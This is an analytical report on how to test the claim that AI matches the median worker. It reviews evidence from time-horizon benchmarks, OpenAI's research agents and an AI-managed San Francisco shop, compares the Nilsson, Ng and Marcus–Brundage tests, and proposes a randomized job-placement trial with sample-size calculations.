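Success falls with task length and has risen quickly over time, as on METR's tasks. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is very rough, since two points can't test the shape of a curve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes from similar data at Google. Naam estimates that these horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter than METR-style projections imply.

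Part of that gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers start without prior familiarity with the work, and Naam mentions an estimate that someone who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. If so, METR's work week would take that person about four hours, not very far above 2.2. Naam's larger ratios are also based on projections from a general index of model ability, not on direct measurements of time horizons. A gap between benchmark tasks and real ones probably does exist, but it is likely to be several times smaller than 33.

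### A research assistant at OpenAI

Success rates varied widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An employee with these results would be good at watching a process and reporting on it, but would need a colleague for most of the engineering.

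Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement. They could also hide some of the progress, since researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. Nobody gave a sample of the same tasks to human engineers, so we don't know what the median engineer would have scored. That score would be below 100%, because people given vague requests in chat messages also need to ask for help with some of them.

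Asking for help is normal at work, and the agents often needed it to succeed. For tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the successful runs over six months needed at least one human intervention, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи, ніж дослідники*, an account of OpenAI's September report. An employer would want to know how long the interventions took. A five-minute answer to a sensible question would barely reduce the benefit of using an agent, but an hour spent finding out why an experiment went wrong could cancel it.

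The result most favorable to AI comes from a small poll. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer helped by a 2024 model. This is close to a hiring decision, but the respondents work for the company that makes the model. They were also choosing an assistant for themselves, so an expert would still decide what to do and notice when something was wrong. In September, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still set the priorities and assessed the results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

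### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave in real situations, tried leaving the planning to the agent. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco run by an agent named Luna. The company signed a three-year lease and then let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", according to a company blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna had $100,000 and one instruction, to make a profit.

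Luna chose the products, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired some of them. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the employees greet customers and restock the shelves. By June, Andon Labs also had a café. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent there delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents, and it hired a barista when the café needed one.

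So an agent can now do nearly everything that benchmarks leave out, though not always well. Luna found out what the shop needed, coordinated people and carried on after its mistakes, some of which were elementary. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions trouble with employees' schedules and large orders that the shop didn't need, such as the candles in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

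This is hard to compare with the median shop manager's performance, because Andon Labs didn't give a person the same lease and $100,000. New managers also order too much and muddle the schedule, and plenty of new shops lose money. The founders' stated aim, in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, was to see how models behave in situations that will become common, not whether they do better than people. The shop shows that an AI can occupy a manager's position, but it would take a year's accounts and some similar shops with human managers to show that it is good at the job.

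### Getting better at the job

METR's comparison with new hires favors models in one respect, because new hires improve with experience. In an invented example, a bookkeeper and a model each do 100 assignments a month and start with mistakes in 10% of them. The bookkeeper's error rate falls by a tenth each month, while the model's stays the same. Both make 10 mistakes in the first month, so a one-week trial would show no difference between them. By the end of the year, the bookkeeper's error rate is below 3%, and the bookkeeper has made about 72 mistakes, compared with the model's 120.

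Lasting memory therefore matters to an employer whether or not it belongs in a definition of intelligence. An agent can look up in its notes who approves expenses or which client always pays late, but notes are a poor substitute for practice.

Models improve mostly because developers replace them with new versions. On OpenAI's tasks of two to four hours, the failure rate fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, and few employees improve that much in that time. A new version is better at programming or accounting in general, but it has no more information about the firm using it, and it can be worse at something the firm depended on. In a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi found that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants, a fault that earlier models seemed to have overcome. After an upgrade, a manager would therefore want to start checking the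 model's work again.

### Changing the job to suit the machine

Someone could reply that this comparison is unfair to AI because people designed jobs around human limits. One person does invoices, payroll and phone calls partly because explaining each client to three people would take too long. Agents can read a client's file in seconds, so a firm could split the work into short, well-defined pieces, run many agents at once and check everything. It would then hardly matter that no single agent could hold the job.

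Some firms already work this way. About two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had four or more agents running at the same time during peak use, and Andon Labs' café divides its manager's work among several agents. Agents can also cost less than people. An early user of Astra, writing in Latent Space, put the cost of one engineering project at $100 over two days, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. But costs rise with heavy use. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices.

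The reply is right about the economics. Suppose 10 of the 40 hours in a working week go to deciding what to do and checking the results, and agents do the other 30 at almost no cost. One person could then do the work of four, and a firm might cut three of every four jobs even though the AI couldn't hold any of them. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise the figure above four while those 10 hours remain, and the gain is smaller if checking the agents' work takes longer than checking a colleague's.

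But some of what makes a job hard has nothing to do with the worker's limits. An AI doing the job would still have to deal with a supplier who bills twice or a client who changes the order on Friday afternoon. If the work is split into well-defined pieces, somebody has to define them, and METR and OpenAI both found that models are weakest at choosing what to do.

Reorganizing the work also changes the claim. A firm built around a model can need fewer workers even if the model doesn't match the median worker. If the job is redesigned to suit the AI, the people in the comparison should get the same benefit, including agents of their own. A model working alone would then have to match a median worker who is running several agents, which is much harder than matching the median worker of 2022, whom Altman had in mind.

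## How to test the claim that an AI matches the median worker

Altman described AGI as a median human whom you could hire as a co-worker, so the natural test is to hire an AI and see how well it does the job. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* likewise proposes asking whether AI can "hold down a job" instead of whether it can think. No one seems to have published a trial of this on a random sample of jobs. Three existing proposals are fairly close to such a trial, and a good way to check each one is to ask whether a median human would pass.

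### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers would measure progress by the fraction they could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the proposal at length. As *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) points out, Nilsson cared whether a machine could do the useful things people do, not whether it could pass for a person.

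Nilsson listed 22 sample jobs, including receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counselor. According to the slides for his later lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), they came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He expected colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate them all, and replied that "humans do all of those things".

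Humans collectively do all 22 jobs in Nilsson's test, but no one person can do them all. A financial examiner usually can't repair small engines or counsel couples. A median adult could do their own job and, with little training, some entry-level ones, such as washing dishes and packing boxes by hand. If that came to 6 of the 22 jobs, the adult would score 27%. So a system could fail the test badly and still be as employable as most people.

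Nilsson later relaxed the test, according to *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI. Machines would only need to be able to automate the jobs, because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggests giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a truck driver's license. That would be much cheaper than employing the machine, but GPT-4's bar exam result shows that an exam can reveal little about the work.

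The fraction of jobs is also a poor measure of progress because it gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Nilsson left "acceptably" undefined, so two testers could watch the same machine and disagree about whether it had passed.

### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposes giving an AI or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and ordinary software, including Zoom. A judge designs several days of remote work for the candidate. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call center operator, then have the candidate take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

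This test improves on a fixed benchmark because the candidate has to learn something and developers can't prepare for a task the judge hasn't revealed. But the judge can choose an unrepresentative task, and a few days is too short to show whether the candidate gets better at the job or slowly makes a mess of the records.

The standard is also above the median. If "skilled" means better than most people in the occupation, the median call center operator fails. If the judge picks a job that takes years to learn, such as tax law, nearly everyone outside that profession fails too.

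Ng doesn't say how many judges or tasks there should be, which matters because a weak system can pass by luck. If a developer arranges ten tests for a system with a 10% chance of passing each one, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Ng says it would be good if every AI failed, because that would deflate the hype. Developers who want a pass and critics who would welcome a failure should have to agree on the rules before anyone sees a result.

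### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out a bet they made on December 30, 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without making things up.
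4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
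10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The ten tasks can't be done by ten entirely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed if it takes no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges decides who wins. Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if he lost, and Brundage would give $20,000 if he lost.

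Marcus and Brundage say that you might expect ordinary adults to do four of the ten tasks, that two need experts, and that four are at the limit of the most proficient humans. An ordinary adult would therefore score 4 at most. Someone who was also an expert lawyer and programmer would score 6 and still need two of the four hardest tasks to pass. This supports Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Eight out of ten would be strong evidence of breadth, as both bettors say, but failing is not evidence that an AI is below the median worker.

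Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (September 3, 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That may already be out of date. Live Science reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than human solvers on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra also helped put the Navier–Stokes proof into checkable form, but the suggested standard for the tenth task is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

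### A trial in real posts

The design below compares an AI with ordinary members of an occupation over a long period, which none of the proposals above does. It is original to this report, and a tester could reasonably change many of its numbers.

1. **State the claim.** The tester writes down which system, which workers, what kind of work and for how long. An example would be "GPT-6.2 Astra, in a named harness, does remote work in the United States about as well as the median worker in each occupation, over six months and at no greater cost." The claim has to name the harness, and also the version on sale. OpenAI gives Astra's most dangerous cyber capabilities only to vetted users, according to Business Standard, so a firm filling a security job may not get the same Astra that OpenAI tested.

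2. **Draw the posts at random.** An occupation with a million workers should be a thousand times as likely to come up as one with a thousand. The tester reports remote and physical work separately. If a third of workers had remote jobs, a model that matched the median in all of those and could do no physical work would match it for a third of the workforce, and a single combined score would hide this.

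3. **Assign the posts by coin toss.** The tester finds pairs of similar vacancies, such as two bookkeeping posts at small firms, and the coin decides which one gets the AI. The other firm hires a person in its usual way. Both firms must agree beforehand to accept either, and the tester reports how many refused. Firms with tidy digital records may be the most willing, and those are probably the firms where an AI does best.

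4. **Give both the same conditions.** For six months, the AI and the person get the same introduction to the firm, the same software and deadlines, and the same chance to ask questions. The tester publishes results for the first and last months separately, because people usually improve with practice and a model may not.

5. **Score the work blind where possible.** Outside assessors from the occupation score samples of the work without knowing who did it. Colleagues will know, and assessors may recognize a model's style, so they should also guess which work is the AI's. If they guess right far more than half the time, the blinding failed. Records that need no opinion, such as late payments and errors found in an audit, count as well.

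6. **Score existing staff too.** New hires are not necessarily typical of their occupation. Scoring a sample of existing workers in the same way shows where the median lies and how widely workers differ. If the new hires are still well below that median after six months, matching them isn't enough to support the claim.

7. **Log all human help and all costs.** *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) has a usable rule: a brief check of the kind a supervisor would give anyone's work is fine, but if somebody has to revise the work substantially, the AI did not do it independently. Suppose a person costs $1,200 a week, and the AI costs $500 but needs eight extra hours from a colleague at $50 an hour. The AI's real cost is $900.

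8. **Fix the pass mark beforehand.** The tester publishes it, with the method of analysis, before anyone starts work.

### How many posts the trial needs

A trial can show that an AI is not worse than people by more than a stated margin, but it can't show that the AI is exactly as good, because there is always some uncertainty. Medical researchers call this kind of test a non-inferiority trial and use it to compare a cheaper drug with the standard one.

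Take a margin of 0.3 standard deviations of workers' scores within an occupation. If scores follow a bell curve, so that the mean and the median are the same, an AI exactly at the margin would be at about the 38th percentile. The number of posts needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 137.4, which rounds up to 138

- 1.645 limits the risk of a false pass. An AI that is really 0.3 standard deviations worse will pass only 5% of the time.
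- 0.842 gives an AI that really equals the human hires an 80% chance of passing.
- The 2 is there because scores vary in both groups.

So the trial needs 138 posts with an AI and 138 with a person. The choice of margin matters a great deal:

| Margin, in standard deviations | Percentile of an AI exactly at the margin | Posts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31st | 50 |
| 0.3 | 38th | 138 |
| 0.2 | 42nd | 310 |
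| 0.1 | 46th | 1,237 |

A margin of 0.3 is a compromise. It corresponds to the 38th percentile, and many employers would accept a worker at that level, but a critic could fairly call it "slightly below the median" and demand a stricter test with 310 posts.

Matching could reduce the number needed. If the scores in paired posts correlate at 0.5, because some firms are easier to work for, about 69 pairs would be enough. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so planning for 138 would be safer.

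Careless scoring helps the AI in this kind of trial because it makes real gaps look smaller. If half of the variance in the scores comes from assessors' inconsistency, a real gap of 0.42 standard deviations shows up as only 0.3. Two assessors should score each post independently, and the tester should publish how often they agree.

### Why the post is the unit

Copies of a model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so running 10,000 copies doesn't give 10,000 independent observations. If the model misreads the way one firm records refunds, every copy at that firm will probably misread it. Testing more copies there measures the model's performance at that firm more precisely but gives hardly any information about other firms.

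Suppose a tester puts ten copies of an AI in each of 14 firms, and the scores of copies in the same firm correlate at 0.5. The standard correction divides the 140 copies by 1 + 9 × 0.5, so they give about as much information as 25 independent posts, far short of 138.

Counting posts also settles how to handle people who quit. If a new bookkeeper leaves in the third month, the firm hires a replacement, and the post's score includes the weeks when nobody did the accounts. Dropping that post would make the human group look better than it was, because people who stay probably perform better than those who leave.

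### What an average can hide

Suppose the trial covers 20 equally common occupations. The AI is 0.4 standard deviations better than the median worker in 17 of them and 2 standard deviations worse in the other three. Its average is (17 × 0.4 − 3 × 2) ÷ 20, or 0.04 standard deviations better, so it will probably pass. But in those three occupations it is at about the 2nd percentile, and a firm would want to replace a worker who performed at that level.

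With seven posts per group in each occupation (140 per group in total), the margin of error for a single occupation is about 0.9 standard deviations. That is small enough to detect a shortfall of 2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.5. Establishing the 0.3 margin separately in all 20 occupations would require 138 posts per group in each, or 2,760 per group in total.

Uneven performance also undermines the figure of 138, which holds only if the AI's advantage or disadvantage is the same in every occupation. If it varies as much as in this example, and the 20 occupations are a random sample of all occupations, an AI that equals people on average would have less than a 40% chance of passing. If the occupation were instead drawn at random for each pair, about 188 pairs would bring the chance back to 80%.

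### Cost, law, changing models and fairness

Cost is the most obvious objection to the trial. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that tests run by people are too expensive to scale and that nobody can reproduce the interactions exactly. It proposes instead to test whether a machine can acquire language. For 138 posts over about 125 working days, the AI alone would cost $1.7 million at $100 a day each, or $41 million at the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher used in October. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2% of what Nvidia put into OpenAI in February, and the firms would get six months of work in return. To check reproducibility, a second team could draw another random sample of posts, as pollsters do, and see whether it got a similar result.

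Legal restrictions are harder to work around. An AI can't hold a license to practice law or nursing, and some firms can't let outside software see their clients' data. In some of these jobs, a licensed person could review and sign the work, and the tester would count that person's time as help. If that isn't possible, the tester should leave the occupation out and report how many workers it employs. If the omitted occupations employ 30% of remote workers, the result covers only the other 70%.

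Models also change faster than the trial can finish. Less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. The tester could ask the developer to keep one version running for six months, which would give a clear result, but the model may be obsolete by the end. Or the tester could evaluate the service as an employer would experience it, including upgrades. Either is fine if the tester chooses in advance. thezvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it isn't safe to assume a newer version would do at least as well.

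Comparing an AI with a person is a fair way to test the claim that it matches the median worker, because the claim itself makes that comparison. But Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who also framed the mathematics task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, warns in a chapter for the OECD that such a comparison may reveal little about how useful the AI is, because new technology often transforms a whole process instead of taking over one person's part in it. That is a good reason to run a second trial, in which whole firms reorganize around AI and compete with firms that don't.

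The trial tests one system in dozens of occupations, which could also seem unfair because a median person would fail in most of the 138 posts. But each score compares the AI only with people who do that job, so a pass would mean matching the median worker in many occupations, not resembling the median person. Someone who wants to make a narrower claim can run the trial in a single occupation.

### Cheaper substitutes

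Most testers won't be able to place AI systems in 138 jobs. The alternatives below are in order of how much they could reveal about the median worker. That depends mainly on how much of the real job each test includes and whether it measures ordinary workers in the same way as the AI.

1. **The same trial in one occupation.** This still needs about 138 posts per group, but one set of software, assessors and training materials would serve them all. It supports a claim about bookkeepers, say, and no one else.
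2. **Ng's test with random jobs.** The tester would draw the jobs at random, use many judges and compare the AI with randomly chosen workers instead of skilled ones. It includes training and feedback but lasts only days.
3. **Samples of paid work.** GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already provide realistic assignments. Giving each assignment to several randomly chosen workers would supply the human comparison that both lack.
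4. **Time horizons.** They show how long a task an agent can finish, but almost entirely for technical work.
5. **Workers' ratings.** *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labor market. But its filter flags any task that needs more than text, even sending an email, and much of a receptionist's job would fall foul of that.
6. **Exams in the occupation's own subject.** Phillip Ackerman, in *Abilities and skills*, recommends comparing people and AI on domain knowledge and skills instead of broad abilities such as intelligence. An accounting exam is therefore better than an IQ test here, though it measures what someone knows about accounting more than how well they keep accounts.
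7. **Expert panels.** David Dorsey describes having computer scientists, psychologists and people from the occupation judge whether AI could perform each activity in the O\*NET database. This is quick and covers every occupation, but nobody has to watch an AI do the work. The answers also depend on how abstractly the database describes an activity.

It makes sense to use the less expensive methods first. If an AI fails most ordinary work samples in an occupation, there is little point in giving it a job there for six months.

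### What each result would justify

With 138 posts per group, the margin of error on the average difference is about 0.20 standard deviations, using the same 5% risk on each side. The tester can therefore say in advance what each result would mean:

| AI's average score compared with people's, in standard deviations | What one could say |
|---|---|
| More than 0.20 above | The AI does better than the median worker |
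| Between 0.10 below and 0.20 above | The AI matches the median worker, within the margin |
| 0.10 to 0.20 below | The trial did not settle it |
| 0.20 to 0.50 below | The AI is worse, but perhaps not by more than the margin |
| More than 0.50 below | The AI is clearly worse, and the claim is false for this system |

These statements apply to the average over the occupations in the trial, and only to the version and harness that the tester used. If the posts were all remote, the tester has to write "remote worker" instead of "worker". If the AI passed only with much more help than the new hires got, the tester can say only that the AI and a part-time supervisor together matched the median worker, though that combination could still be very good value for the firm.

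A pass would not rule out rare disasters. Even if none of the 138 AI posts had a serious incident, such as a large payment to a fraudster, the true rate could still be about 2% of posts every six months. A firm would want to know that before relying on hundreds of AI workers.

A pass would also not settle whether the system has general intelligence, because a bundle of separate programs, one for each occupation, could produce the same scores. The tester could check for this by inventing jobs with new procedures after the developer has finished the system, then training both the people and the AI for them from scratch. A bundle of fixed programs would have no program for those jobs, whereas the median worker would usually learn them after a few slow weeks.
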